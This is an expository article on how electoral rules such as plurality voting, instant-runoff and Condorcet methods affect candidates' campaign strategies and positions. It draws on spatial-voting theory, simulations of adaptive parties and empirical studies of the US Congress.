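Three candidates each belong to one of three groups of voters. No group has a majority. Suppose the groups have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the voters, and call the candidates 1, 2 and 3 after their groups. Each candidate chooses between a broad campaign, which is worth u to every voter, and a targeted one, which is worth 1 to her own group and nothing to anybody else. If u is 0.6, the broad campaign is better for voters on average, because a targeted one yields at most 0.4. Voters judge a candidate by this formula:

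value of a candidate = value of her campaign promise + valence − distance between her group and the voter's

Valence is a candidate's general appeal. It depends on events during the campaign, so candidates choose their promises before they know their valence. Distance is how far apart two groups are in ideology, religion, ethnicity or region. Voters vote sincerely, and each candidate tries to maximize their chance of winning.

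The usual argument for IRV works if all three groups are very loyal. Suppose every group ranks its own candidate first, and group 3 is equally distant from the other two. Under plurality voting, candidate 1 wins with 40 percent as long as she keeps her own group, so she has no reason to promise the others anything, and a targeted campaign is the safest way to keep her group. Under IRV, candidate 3 is eliminated and her voters decide between 1 and 2. If candidate 2 campaigns broadly and candidate 1 doesn't, candidate 1 needs a valence at least 0.6 higher than candidate 2's to win these voters. If both campaign broadly, she only has to match candidate 2's valence. Both therefore campaign broadly.

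The prediction reverses when groups 2 and 3 are close to each other and both far from group 1, as in a district where Democrats are the largest group but moderate and conservative Republicans together are a majority. Suppose groups 2 and 3 are only 0.3 apart and always rank candidate 1 last, and group 1 always votes for her.

Under plurality voting, candidate 2 can win only if groups 2 and 3 both vote for her, because group 2's 35 percent is less than candidate 1's 40. Under IRV, she needs only group 2's first-choice votes. Candidate 3, with 25 percent, is then eliminated, all of candidate 3's votes transfer to candidate 2, and candidate 2 wins by 60 to 40. The table shows how high candidate 2's valence has to be, compared with candidate 3's, if candidate 3 campaigns broadly.

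| Candidate 2's campaign | To win under plurality voting | To win under IRV |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | At least 0.3 higher | No more than 0.3 lower |
| Targeted at group 2 | At least 0.9 higher | No more than 0.7 lower |

A targeted campaign reduces candidate 2's chances under plurality voting because it makes group 3 harder to win, but improves them under instant-runoff voting (IRV) because it makes group 2 easier to keep. The same holds if candidate 3 runs a targeted campaign.

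The reversal occurs because candidate 2 has to beat a different opponent in the first count. Under plurality voting she must finish ahead of candidate 1, and for that she needs the whole majority. Under IRV she only has to finish ahead of candidate 3, and she has no reason to court candidate 3's voters because their second preferences are certain to go to her. Buisseret and Prato conclude that the two rules give candidates different incentives only when first and second preferences are not equally contested. IRV broadens campaigns when second preferences are more contested and narrows them when first preferences are.

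If candidate 2 wins with a targeted campaign, voters get 0.35 on average from her promise instead of 0.6. That doesn't make plurality voting better for the majority. When both candidates campaign broadly under that rule and their valences differ by less than 0.3, groups 2 and 3 split their votes and candidate 1 wins, although 60 percent of voters like her least.

Judging by the ballots, both cases occurred in Alaska's August 2022 election. Of the Palin voters who named a second choice, 90 percent chose Begich. He could count on their support if Palin was eliminated first, so his main problem was to finish ahead of her, as in the divided majority. But only 64 percent of the Begich voters who named a second choice preferred Palin to Peltola. Palin had to compete for Begich voters' second preferences, and a broader campaign might have helped her.

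Buisseret and Prato assume that voters are sincere, partly because strategic voting under IRV is complicated. With three candidates, a strategic voter would have to consider twelve kinds of close race under IRV, compared with three under plurality voting. The two argue that their main results should still hold if some voters are strategic, and they report that the results also hold when voters abstain or rank only some candidates.

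### Loyalty, cost and the number of candidates

Under plurality voting with several serious contenders, a candidate can win with a minority of the votes, and all three approaches imply that concentrating on that minority often helps. The exception is a candidate like number 2 in the divided majority, who is not the leader and must unite two groups to win. Myerson and Ogren also agree, using quite different methods, that rules designed to give minorities seats encourage narrower appeals than single-winner rules do.

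The three studies treat voters' loyalty differently. In Myerson's model no voter starts out loyal to a candidate, so candidates choose at random which voters to favor. Buisseret and Prato's results depend on how loyal each group is and to whom. Ogren averages his scores over simulated electorates with many patterns of loyalty. IRV can therefore give candidates more balanced incentives than plurality voting on average, as Ogren finds, and still narrow their appeals in a district where two similar groups face a larger one, as Buisseret and Prato find.

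The models also differ in what candidates give up to appeal to a voter. Myerson's candidates can give more to one voter only by giving less to another, and Buisseret and Prato's lose support from other groups when they favor their own. Ogren's candidates give up nothing to nudge a voter, and every voter responds equally to a nudge. His scores therefore measure how much a voter's goodwill helps a candidate, but not what the candidate would have to give up to win it. A hostile voter whose goodwill helps a third as much as the average voter's may still be a good target if she is easy to please, and a poor one if any concession to her would anger the candidate's own supporters.

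All three also take the number of candidates as given, although it strongly affects the results in each. Under plurality voting, going from five serious candidates to two halves the Gini coefficient of the promises in Myerson's model. In Buisseret and Prato's divided majority, if candidate 3 withdrew, candidate 2 would win by 60 to 40 under either rule and could promise whatever she liked.

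## How positions shift from one election to the next

An equilibrium is a good prediction only if one exists and candidates can find it. With two or more policy dimensions, usually no equilibrium exists, even for two candidates. Real campaigns also know much less about voters than the candidates in the Hotelling–Downs game do. Some researchers therefore model candidates and parties that learn by trial and error over many elections.

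### Why a second issue removes the equilibrium

Suppose three voters care about taxes and immigration, and positions on each issue run from 0 to 100. Ann's favorite policy is (40, 40), Bea's is (60, 40) and Cal's is (50, 60). Each voter prefers the platform closest to their favorite.

Any platform that is not on the straight line through Ann's and Bea's favorites loses to a rival platform moved straight toward that line, because the rival platform is closer to what both voters want, and the two of them are a majority. An unbeatable platform would therefore have to lie on that line. By the same argument, it would also have to lie on the line through Bea's and Cal's favorites and the line through Ann's and Cal's. No point is on all three lines, so every platform loses to some other platform.

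A series of majority votes can therefore go on without end, and it can lead far from where it began:

| Vote | Old platform | New platform | Voters who prefer the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (50, 46) | (50, 35) | Ann and Bea |
| 2 | (50, 35) | (69, 45) | Bea and Cal |
| 3 | (69, 45) | (28, 66) | Ann and Cal |
| 4 | (28, 66) | (28, 15) | Ann and Bea |

In each election, the new platform beats the old one by two votes to one, yet all three voters like the last platform less than the first. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that this is the normal case. *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1993) describes his result as showing that, under quite general conditions, a series of majority votes like this can lead to any platform in the policy space.

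Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an equilibrium requires voters to be arranged symmetrically. For example, suppose one voter is at (50, 50) and four others are at (30, 50), (70, 50), (50, 30) and (50, 70). Nobody can beat a candidate at (50, 50), because any other platform attracts at most one voter from each opposite pair, and the voter in the middle opposes it. But if the voter at (50, 70) moves to (52, 70), a platform very slightly to the right of (50, 50) and even more slightly below it wins by three votes to two.

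McKelvey's theorem describes which platforms a series of votes could reach, but candidates who want to win would avoid many of them. In the example, (50, 46) is closer than (28, 15) to every voter, so it beats every platform that (28, 15) beats, and no candidate has a reason to choose (28, 15). McKelvey showed in 1986 that the platforms left after removing such inferior ones lie in a limited region, and that his bound on the region's size is tighter when voters' positions are more symmetric.

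### Two parties that search for votes

If every platform can be beaten by another, a fully informed challenger can always defeat the incumbent. In practice, challengers often lose and platforms are fairly stable. *Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1992) simulates parties that learn about voters only through polls and improve their platforms step by step. Their 1993 paper extends the model to 2,501 voters and ten issues with nine possible positions each, which makes about 3.5 billion platforms. Each voter has a favorite position on every issue and cares about each issue strongly, weakly or not at all.

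1. Two parties start with random platforms. One is the incumbent and keeps its platform for the next election.
2. The challenger tries out variations on its own platform, about 40 in the main version, and polls 251 random voters.
3. It runs on the variation that polled best. The winner becomes the incumbent, and the loser starts searching again.

The parties searched for platforms in one of three ways. Some polled many nearby platforms and adopted the best. Others made one small change at a time and kept it if it helped, a method called hill-climbing. The rest used a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of successful platforms and adds random changes.

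All three methods led to moderate platforms. By the fourth election, the winners' platforms were among the 1 percent closest to what voters wanted. The parties' platforms kept moving within the central region instead of settling at one point. The challenger won almost every time in the first election but only about a quarter of the time by the tenth. A platform that could beat the incumbent usually existed, as McKelvey's theorem implies, but a party that could test only a few nearby platforms often failed to find one.

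When voters cared most about issues on which they held moderate views, the parties quickly took similar positions. When voters cared most about issues on which they held extreme views, small changes in platform more often lost votes even though a larger change would have gained them. Hill-climbing parties, which adopted only small changes that gained votes, then got stuck, and platforms stayed farther apart.

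Instability also depends on voters reacting sharply to small differences. In the triangle, a tiny change of platform can win Ann's whole vote. Miller and Stadler, in *The Dynamics of Adaptive Parties under Spatial Voting*, assume instead that a voter is more likely, but not certain, to choose the party she prefers. Under that assumption, two parties that gradually move in whatever direction gains votes reach the same stable platform wherever they start. This platform is the average of voters' favorites, weighted by how strongly they feel. If Ann, Bea and Cal feel equally strongly, it would be about (50, 47).

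Parties can also learn from election results. *Moving with the Mandate* (Smirnov and Fowler, 2003) simulates two parties that care about policy and use the last election's result to revise their beliefs about the electorate. In the simulations, the larger the winner's margin, the more both parties shift toward the policies the winner prefers.

### Copying earlier winners

Under plurality voting with more than two candidates, there may be no equilibrium even when positions lie on a single line. In *Replicating Electoral Success*, Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues (2024) studied where candidates end up if they copy past winners. Each generation has a great many plurality elections with k candidates each, and every candidate takes the position of a randomly chosen winner from the previous generation. Voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the first generation of candidates is symmetric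 around 50, with no two at exactly the same point.

With two candidates, the one nearer to 50 wins, so the winner is outside the range from 40 to 60 only if both candidates are. The share of winners outside the range is therefore the square of the share of candidates outside it. If the first candidates are spread evenly along the line, 80 percent of them are outside the range. The share of winners outside it is 64 percent in the first generation, then 41, 17 and 3 percent, and below 0.1 percent in the fifth.

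Tomlinson and colleagues prove that candidates also gather at 50 when there are three or four per election, but not when there are five or more. This is because a candidate with rivals on both sides loses votes to both. Suppose all the candidates stand between 25 and 75. Anyone between two others gets half the distance between them, which is less than 25 votes, while the leftmost and rightmost candidates get more than 25 each. Only those two can win, so a candidate at 50 wins only if all her rivals are on the same side of her. With k candidates, the chance of that is (1/2)^(k−2). Her position becomes more common if this is higher than the average candidate's chance, 1/k, and rarer if it is lower.

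| Candidates per election | Chance that a candidate at 50 wins | Average chance | Change in the number of candidates at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | Doubles |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Rises by 50% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | None |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/5 | Falls by 37.5% |
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/6 | Falls by 62.5% |

Elections with four candidates are the borderline case. The number of candidates at exactly 50 stays constant, but the others form a group on each side that keeps moving closer to 50, so convergence is slow.

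For five or more candidates, Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, in the special case where the first generation is spread evenly from 25 to 75, eventually no candidates remain between 34 and 66. Where the candidates go is known only from simulations, which ran 100,000 elections per generation for 200 generations. With five, six or seven candidates, positions tended to form two clusters near 25 and 75, the same positions Palfrey's established parties take to keep out a third party. The results for six and seven candidates were sensitive to small random imbalances between left and right. With eight candidates there were four clusters, which nobody has explained, and with larger numbers, up to 50, there were usually two.

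Tomlinson and colleagues compare the two clusters to Duverger's law. The resemblance is only partial, because every election in the simulation still has at least five candidates, and nothing in the model makes a cluster unite behind one candidate.

Under plurality voting with voters evenly spread, copying leads both three and four candidates to the center, whereas Cox's model has no equilibrium for three and puts four in pairs at 25 and 75. Part of the difference comes from how voters treat candidates who share a position. Cox assumes that they divide equally among them, so one of three candidates at 50 can win by moving to 49. If candidates instead never stand at exactly the same point, one of those near 50 gets all the voters to the right and beats the mover by 50 votes to 49.5. Everyone at 50 is then an equilibrium for any number of candidates. There are many other equilibria too, and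 the copying model shows which kinds of position candidates would reach from a spread-out start.

Candidates' positions also depend on their goals. In large fields, candidates who seek votes spread out much as the voters do, but those who copy previous winners form two clusters, even with 50 candidates, because they learn only from winning positions.

Tomlinson and colleagues also prove that the result for up to four candidates holds approximately if a small share of candidates choose positions at random. In simulations, it also held with bell-shaped and two-peaked electorates, candidates who remembered older elections, and a mix of larger and smaller races. But when candidates copied runners-up as well as winners, three or four candidates formed two clusters, as five usually do. Real politicians may well imitate a strong loser, so this seriously limits the prediction that small fields converge.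 Mistakes in copying can have the opposite effect. When they were large enough, six candidates gathered at the center.

### Rules of thumb for several parties

Where seats are roughly proportional to votes, a party can do well without coming first. Laver (2005), in *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition*, simulated several parties that follow simple rules while voters keep switching to the party that suits them best. The model has two policy dimensions, but one is enough to show how the rules work. Suppose parties L, M and R stand at 30, 44 and 72 on a line and have 37, 21 and 42 votes.

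- A Sticker never changes its position.
- An Aggregator moves to the average position of its supporters. M's supporters lie between 37 and 58, so M would move to 47.5.
- A Hunter repeats any move that won votes and otherwise tries another direction. If L moves from 30 to 35, its votes rise from 37 to 39.5, so it keeps going.
- A Predator moves toward the largest party, so M would move toward R.

The Predator's rule works badly here. If M moves ten points, to 54, it still has 21 votes, because its vote is half the distance between its rivals. It takes five votes from R but loses five to L. L is now the largest party with 42, so M moves back to 44, where R is the largest again. M can repeat this forever without gaining a vote. If all three parties are Aggregators, they move apart instead and settle at 16.7, 50 and 83.3, with a third of the votes each.

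Laver's full simulations gave a similar ranking. Hunters were highly successful when voters' opinions were fixed, and Predators did worst on average, according to Geyer and Mellacher's *Simulating Party Competition in Dynamic Voter Distributions* (2024). In *Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator*, Lehrer and Schumacher explain that the Hunter's rule is good at finding where voters are concentrated. Aggregators represent people better because they spread out across the electorate. Lehrer and Schumacher's own simulations add coalition bargaining under perfectly proportional elections, and there Aggregators also produced the governments whose policies best matched voters' preferences.

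Laver and Sergenti, in *Party Competition*, found that parties satisfied with a modest vote share often did better than parties that kept searching for more votes. *A tournament of party decision rules* pitted rules submitted by researchers against each other. The winning rule also settled for a good enough result in the short run. It exploited the choices of successful rivals and avoided attacking parties that used the same rule. These findings all come from simulations and depend on which rules competed.

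### When voters change their minds

In all the models so far, voters' favorite positions stay fixed. Geyer and Mellacher let them change in Laver's model, using this formula for each policy dimension:

new position = (1 − α − β) × old position + α × average of like-minded voters + β × position of the voter's party

Here α is the influence of other voters and β is the influence of the party. Voters count as like-minded if they are within a set distance of each other. Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.1. A voter at 40 moves to 42.8 if like-minded voters average 44 and the voter's party stands at 60.

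This changed which rule did best in the simulations. Aggregators won most often under a wide range of conditions, and Hunters did much worse than with fixed voters. Predators could beat Aggregators when parties influenced voters strongly and voters influenced each other little. One likely reason is that a large party then draws voters toward its position, so a Predator arrives where voters are gathering. That advantage disappeared when Geyer and Mellacher added random changes of opinion. Voters and parties became more polarized when parties influenced voters and people listened only to others at a moderate distance, but less polarized when everyone listened to everyone.

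More open-minded voters can drive candidates apart. *Candidate Voter Dynamics* (Borgers, Dragovic and Kirshtein, 2025) models voters on a line who move toward each other's opinions, and closer opinions attract them more. Open-mindedness is the greatest distance at which one voter can still influence another. If it is an eighth of the line, voters settle into five clusters, and if it is three-eighths, they all come to agree. Each candidate moves in whatever direction gains votes, and voters may stay home if even the nearer candidate is far away.

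In one set of simulations, the left candidate adapted ten times as fast as the right one. When voters were less open-minded, the two ended up at the same position, but more open-minded voters led them to come close and then separate. The left candidate had moved past the center to compete with the right one, then turned back to win the voters who eventually gathered in the center in greater numbers.

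The result could switch from one outcome to the other with a small change in open-mindedness, in voters' willingness to support distant candidates, or in how readily a candidate moved. With three candidates, too, positions did not always come together or stay together. Borgers and colleagues give examples rather than proofs and say they have no overall picture of how the outcome depends on these quantities.

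The winning policy may change voters' opinions. Mukherjee (2026), in *Geometric comparisons of electoral rules under feedback*, assumes that voters move toward the winning policy and, in most versions of the model, that more distant voters move a larger fraction of the way. In one example, which has an exact solution, one camp of voters is at 0, another is at 100, and each voter moves 20 percent of the way to the policy plus 0.2 percentage points for each point of distance.

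- If the policy is 50, voters in both camps move 30 percent of the way, which is 15 points. The gap between the camps shrinks from 100 to 70.
- If the policy is 0, the camp at 100 moves 40 percent of the way, which is 40 points, and the other camp stays where it is. The gap shrinks to 60.

The extreme policy leaves less disagreement, but only one camp moves. Mukherjee proves that this holds whenever the distance voters move rises more than proportionally with their distance from the policy. If all voters move the same fraction of the way, the choice of policy does not affect the gap between the camps. The paper also proves upper limits on how widely voters can be spread after an election.

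The simulations have two policy dimensions. In one set, a computer repeatedly chose either the policy that minimized the distance to the farthest voter or the one that would leave voters least spread out after the next round. After 12 rounds, voters' positions varied about 28 times as much under the first goal as under the second. In another set, voters were also drawn to the average voter, and those far from the policy moved away from it. When the two main camps differed in size, choosing policies to reduce the overall spread did reduce it, but the camps ended farther apart than under the other goal in 21 of 24 cases.

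Mukherjee also compared plurality voting with score voting, in which voters give each candidate a number and the highest average wins. The same six candidates ran under both rules, with 72 voters in one camp and 168 in the other. In 63 of 64 electorates, score voting elected a candidate near the middle, while plurality elected one near the edge on the larger camp's side. The distance from the winner to the farthest voter was smaller under score voting, but after voters shifted in response to the winner, they were more spread out than under plurality. The comparison covers only one election with fixed candidates, and voters end up closer together under plurality only if distant voters are strongly drawn to the winner rather than repelled.

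In a separate test, which used plurality voting throughout, candidates moved toward both their supporters and the average voter. In 63 of 64 cases with unequal camps, all 16 elections had the same winners as when positions were fixed, but the policies differed in every election after the first. The moving candidates converged almost completely, and voters ended up more spread out than with fixed candidates.

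### What is known about other voting rules

The simulations with two parties also apply to standard voting rules other than plurality, because these rules all pick the same winner when there are two candidates and voters are sincere. *Opportunist politicians and the evolution of electoral competition* (2006) compares two-party competition in which the winner takes all the spoils of office with competition in which the parties share them in proportion to their votes. Most of the work on three or more candidates concerns plurality voting or proportional vote shares. None of the copying and party models above uses approval voting, and Tomlinson and colleagues leave two-round runoffs, IRV and the Borda count to later work.

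When positions lie on a line, Condorcet methods always elect the candidate nearest to the median. Candidates who copy past winners therefore move toward the center however many are running, and faster when there are more than two. With five candidates, the winner is outside the range from 40 to 60 only if all five are. If starting positions are equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the share of winners outside that range falls to 33 percent after one generation and 0.4 percent after two.

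Part of the argument about plurality voting also applies to IRV. If all the candidates stand between 25 and 75, the one with the fewest first-place votes always has rivals on both sides, so the count eliminates everyone except the leftmost and rightmost candidates, and the one nearer to 50 wins. As under plurality, a candidate at 50 wins only if all her rivals are on one side of her, so the table of chances above also holds for IRV, and the center empties once there are five or more candidates.

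For IRV, one can also work out where the candidates go. Let p be the share of candidates to the left of some point x below 50, which by symmetry is also the share to the right of 100 − x. The winner is outside the range between these points only if both the leftmost and the rightmost candidates are. With five candidates, the share to the left of x in the next generation is:

10p² − 30p³ + 35p⁴ − 14p⁵

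This is less than p if p is below 0.173 and more than p if p is between 0.173 and 0.5. Positions farther out or farther in than the 17.3 percent mark therefore die out. If the first candidates are spread evenly from 25 to 75, they end up in two clusters at 33.6 and 66.4. If they start the same way under plurality voting, at least the range between those two points ends up empty, so the clusters cannot be closer to the center than under IRV.

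The calculation does not cover candidates who start outside the range from 25 to 75, although IRV's exclusion zone implies that copying would soon leave no candidates in the outer sixths of the line. It also assumes that no two candidates share a position. Paszkowska's 100 imitators could share positions, and under IRV they gathered at or near the center when voters formed a single bell curve.

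## How far candidates can and do move

Candidates in the Hotelling–Downs game, like most of the simulated parties that learn over many elections, change position whenever doing so wins votes. Real politicians may not. If they hardly move, recounts and simulations that hold positions fixed miss less of a voting rule's effect. But a rule can also change who runs, so evidence that individual politicians rarely change position doesn't settle how much those methods miss.

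### What holds candidates in place

The economist Donald Wittman asked in 1977 what happens if candidates care about policy as well as winning, and the political scientist Randall Calvert worked out the first rigorous results in 1985. Fiorina (1999) explains in *Whatever Happened to the Median Voter?* that Calvert found such candidates still meet at the median if they know exactly where it is, because the candidate farther from it loses and gets her rival's policy. If they are unsure where it is, they can take different positions.

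Suppose L would like policy to be 20 and R would like it to be 80. The median voter is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, and each candidate cares only about how far the winner's position is from her own favorite. If R stands at 60, L's choices look like this:

| L's position | L's chance of winning | Winner's position on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 52.5 |
| 40 | 50% | 50 |
| 50 | 75% | 52.5 |

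L does best at 40. Moving to 50 would make her the favorite, but she would give up too much policy. R faces the same tradeoff, so 40 and 60 are an equilibrium. The gap between the candidates is as wide as the range in which the median may lie. The gap narrows by one point for each point of policy that winning office is worth to them. If office is worth 8 points, they stand at 44 and 56, and if it is worth 20 or more, both stand at 50.

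The voting rule doesn't affect this gap while only two candidates run, but the gap leaves room for a newcomer. If the two candidates are at 40 and 60, a third who enters at 50 gets about a tenth of the votes when voters are spread evenly along the line, so she loses under plurality voting and IRV. Under a Condorcet method, she wins whenever the median is between 45 and 55, which is half the time. The choice of rule can therefore matter more when candidates stay apart for their own reasons.

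Fiorina doubted that uncertainty explains why American candidates have grown further apart, since politicians now have far more polling than they used to. He thought a change in who runs was a more promising explanation. Local party organizations once chose candidates mainly for their loyalty and their chance of winning. As those organizations declined, more candidates came from social movements and single-issue groups, and these candidates probably held stronger and more distinctive views.

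Candidates may also stay apart because voters don't believe their promises. The economist Alberto Alesina modeled this in 1988. If there is only one election, L will carry out her favorite policy, 20, once in office, whatever she promised. Voters who foresee this ignore her promises, so she gains nothing by making moderate ones.

Repeated elections can make promises credible. Suppose L's favorite policy is 20, R's is 80, each wins half the time, and each dislikes a policy by the square of its distance from her favorite. If both promise 50 and keep their word, L's loss is 900 in every term. If neither can make a believable promise, policy is 20 half the time and 80 half the time, and L's average loss is 1,800. Once elected, L could break her promise and avoid a loss of 900 in that term. But if nobody trusts either candidate afterwards, her average loss rises by 900 in every later term. She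 therefore keeps her word if each term matters to her at least half as much as the one before. In another equilibrium, everyone expects winners to do as they please, and they do, however much they care about the future.

The political scientist Tim Groseclose showed in 2001 that a small personal advantage, such as experience or a better reputation, can also draw the stronger candidate toward the center and push the weaker one away from it. Suppose voters in the earlier example, with candidates at 44 and 56, like L better as a person. This matters more when the two have similar policies, so suppose it shifts the border between their supporters by 3 points when they stand 12 points apart and by 6 points when they stand 6 apart. L now gains by being close to R, so R has to keep its distance. In equilibrium L stands at 46 and R at 58, and L wins three times out of four.

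Fiorina found little evidence that candidates hold back from moving to the center because supporters far from it would stay home. In American surveys, people who cared which party won were only about 6 percent more likely to vote than people who didn't care.

### Party primaries

In the United States, most candidates have to win a party primary before they face the whole electorate. Suppose one party's primary voters lie evenly between 0 and 50, and candidates at 25 and 45 seek the nomination. If everyone votes for the nearer one, the candidate at 25 gets 70 percent. But if the other party's nominee is at 60 and the median of the whole electorate is 50, the candidate at 25 would lose the general election and the one at 45 would win it. All the primary voters prefer 45 to 60, so if they look ahead, they should nominate the candidate at 45. Whether primaries pull candidates away from the median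 therefore depends on whether primary voters consider who can win the general election.

In *Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?*, Fowler and Fu (2026) measured how much primaries pull members of Congress toward the extremes. States hold their primaries at different times between March and September, so on many votes some members have already won their nomination while others still have to. Fowler and Fu compared members of the same party voting on the same bills, using about eight million individual votes from 1995 to 2022. They counted a vote as extreme if a Republican took the more conservative side or a Democrat the more liberal one.

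After their primaries, House members cast extreme votes 0.23 percentage points less often, and senators 0.69 points less often. House Republicans take the conservative side 55 points more often than House Democrats. If members of both parties always voted as they do after a primary, that gap would shrink by about half a point, or roughly 1 percent.

The design could understate the effect of primaries, because members who have just won one will face another and may not want to look inconsistent. Fowler and Fu looked separately at members unlikely to run again and found an effect only slightly larger. In the House, the effect was 0.39 points for members who had a primary challenger and 0.91 points for those whose main challenger was well funded and more extreme than they were, although the second estimate is imprecise.

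Primaries may have a larger effect on what candidates say than on how they vote. *How Extreme Primary Challengers Increase Polarization in Elections*, published by the advocacy group Unite America, reports that fear of losing a primary changes how incumbents behave during the campaign, even though only four incumbents lost one in 2024. A research summary from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2024) reports that primary winners do not moderate afterwards. It attributes this to conviction among Republicans and suggests that Democrats may still feel bound to groups in the party or see a risk in changing course.

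Fowler and Fu's review of earlier research gives little support to the idea that primaries could also select more extreme people in the first place. When states replaced party conventions with primaries, their members of Congress became, if anything, less extreme.

### Close races for the US House

Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, tested whether politicians adjust their positions to their chances of winning. In Alesina's model, if voters believe candidates' promises, a party that becomes stronger in a district can insist on a policy closer to the one it prefers, so both candidates shift toward its side. If voters don't believe the promises, a change in party strength affects who wins but not what either candidate would do in office.

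Parties are usually strong in a district because its voters agree with them, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. To address this, Lee and colleagues studied House elections between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat received 48 to 52 percent of the vote.

1. Luck largely decides such close races, so the districts that Democrats barely won should resemble those they barely lost. Lee and colleagues checked region, income, education and earlier voting records and found no important differences.
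2. The party that wins has an advantage in the next election because it holds the seat. A Democratic win raised the chance of a Democratic win two years later by 0.48.
3. After that next election, they compared the representatives' voting records in the two groups of districts. They used the scores of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organization, which run from 0 to 100 and rise with liberal votes.

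The difference between the two groups has two parts:

total difference = party gap × change in the chance of a Democratic win + change in candidates' positions

The total difference was 21.2 points. The party gap, which is how differently Democrats and Republicans vote after close races, was 47.6 points. Multiplying it by 0.48 gives 22.8, slightly more than the total difference, which leaves nothing for a change in positions to explain. A Democrat who had to take a seat from the Republicans voted about as liberally as one whose party already held it. The result held in each decade and for other measures of voting records. *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"* (Button, 2018) repeated the analysis with newer methods and data up to 2012 and got the same result.

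The party gap of 47.6 points also rules out full convergence, since candidates who all took the median position would vote alike whichever party won. The finding about movement is less decisive, because an estimate near zero could result from two opposite shifts cancelling out, if both were present. In Groseclose's model, a personal advantage shifts both candidates toward the weaker one's side, as in the move from 44 and 56 to 46 and 58, while in Alesina's model the shift is in the opposite direction.

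The study also takes the nominees' own views as given, and Lee and colleagues point out that it provides little evidence on whether representatives reflect their districts. Primaries, for example, could give each party a nominee close to the party's median voter. The voting rule was the same throughout, so the study shows how politicians respond to better or worse odds of winning, not how they would respond to a rule that changed which positions could win.

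Longer-run evidence suggests that candidates can move more. In *Candidate Positioning in U.S. House Elections*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001) examined House candidates from 1874 to 1996. Most held their national party's positions and moderated very little to suit their districts. But candidates became much more responsive to their districts between the 1940s and the 1970s, and less responsive afterwards, although the basic voting rule hardly changed.

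*How Do Voters Matter?* studies the redrawing of district boundaries after each census, which gives sitting representatives different voters. When a district gains Democratic voters, its representative's roll-call votes move left, partly because a Democrat is more likely to hold the seat and partly because individual representatives change how they vote. The second effect contradicts Lee and colleagues. One possible explanation is that replacing a large group of voters puts more pressure on a politician than changing the chance of winning with the same electorate.

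*Candidate positioning and responsiveness to constituent opinion in the U.S. House* examines why candidates stay away from the median by comparing their positions with a survey-based measure of opinion in each district. The results are evidence against explanations based on voters' preferences and on primaries, and are consistent with the idea that candidates care about policy themselves.

### Moderates who moved away from the center

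The clearest case of politicians changing position in large numbers is a move away from the center. Bonica and Cox (2017) report in *Ideological extremists in the U.S. Congress* that earlier studies attributed about 60 percent of the growth in the gap between the congressional parties to new members who were more extreme than their predecessors, and the other 40 percent to moderates who moved toward the rest of their party during their careers. Most of that movement happened after the mid-1990s.

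Bonica and Cox explain the timing by the fight for control of the House. Before 1994, the Republicans needed a swing of about 8 points across the country to win a majority, which was hardly realistic. After they won in 1994, the minority party was usually within reach of control, so donors, activists and party leaders concentrated on which party would win overall. Voters then paid less attention to the individual candidates. In the Bonica–Cox model, some voters compare the two local candidates and the rest compare the two national parties:

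Democrat's vote share = a × (share closer to the Democratic Party) + (1 − a) × (share closer to the Democratic candidate)

Here *a* is the share of voters who judge by party. The estimates cover 3,957 House and Senate races from 1980 to 2012, with candidates' positions inferred from their donors. Before 1994, about three-quarters of voters in the typical race judged by candidate, and afterwards about one-quarter did.

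Candidates gain much less by moving toward their opponents when fewer voters judge by candidate. Suppose voters follow a bell curve, the race is tied, and the Democrat moves half a standard deviation toward her opponent. The border between their supporters shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation, and about 10 percent of voters lie between the old border and the new one. She gains 7.4 points if three-quarters of voters judge by candidate, but only 2.5 if one-quarter do. With fewer such voters, a moderate also loses less support by voting with her party against her district's wishes.

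This is a reason to doubt that any voting rule would draw candidates to the median if voters mostly judge by party. The evidence for the drift is weaker than the evidence about voters. In their main analysis, Bonica and Cox give each candidate a single position for her whole career, so the 40 percent figure rests on the earlier studies.

Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2024), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, dispute that figure. Scores based on congressional votes depend on which bills come up, so if leaders schedule more votes that divide the parties, moderates will look more extreme even if their opinions haven't changed. The three instead used a questionnaire that Project Vote Smart sent to all candidates in every election year from 1996 to 2008, and kept only the questions that appeared every time.

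The sample had 698 House candidates who answered at least twice. On a scale from −1 to 1, their positions shifted by an average of 0.004 from one election to the next, which is statistically no different from zero. Republicans did not become more conservative, nor Democrats more liberal. Nearly all the growth in the gap between the parties came from new politicians replacing earlier ones, especially among Republicans.

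The candidates did change their answers when events gave them a reason. Between 2004 and 2006, 22 percent switched to favoring withdrawal from Iraq, and only one person switched the other way. So the steady averages probably don't mean that candidates simply copied their old answers. But answering was voluntary, and the sample included only about 28 percent of the members of Congress who served in the period. Moskowitz and colleagues acknowledge that politicians whose views were shifting may have been less likely to respond.

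Both accounts can be right, because a representative can vote with her party more often while giving the same answers to a questionnaire. Neither shows politicians moving toward the median. *Adaptive Representation in the U.S. Congress* (Kaslovsky, Moskowitz and Schneer, 2026) found that members who face an electoral threat keep mostly stable voting records but spend more time in their districts, secure more money for them and sponsor fewer bills on national policy.

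Politicians can move a long way when they switch parties. Shor (2025), in *Out of Step, Out of Party*, identified 532 state legislators who switched between 1974 and 2024. On average, their voting records moved by about two-fifths of the usual distance between the two parties' medians. Switchers often fitted badly in their old party, so other legislators might move less. Still, the size of the change suggests that part of what looks like conviction in a voting record comes from the party.

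### Which models need politicians to change

If most politicians keep their positions, some models of how voting rules affect candidates lose more of their force than others.

| Model | What the rule has to change | Evidence from American legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Hotelling–Downs, the Cox threshold, Myerson and Weber | The positions of candidates who are already running | Little sign of movement toward the median |
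| Simulated IRV candidates with limited flexibility | The same, but over short distances | Possible, since some representatives respond to new voters |
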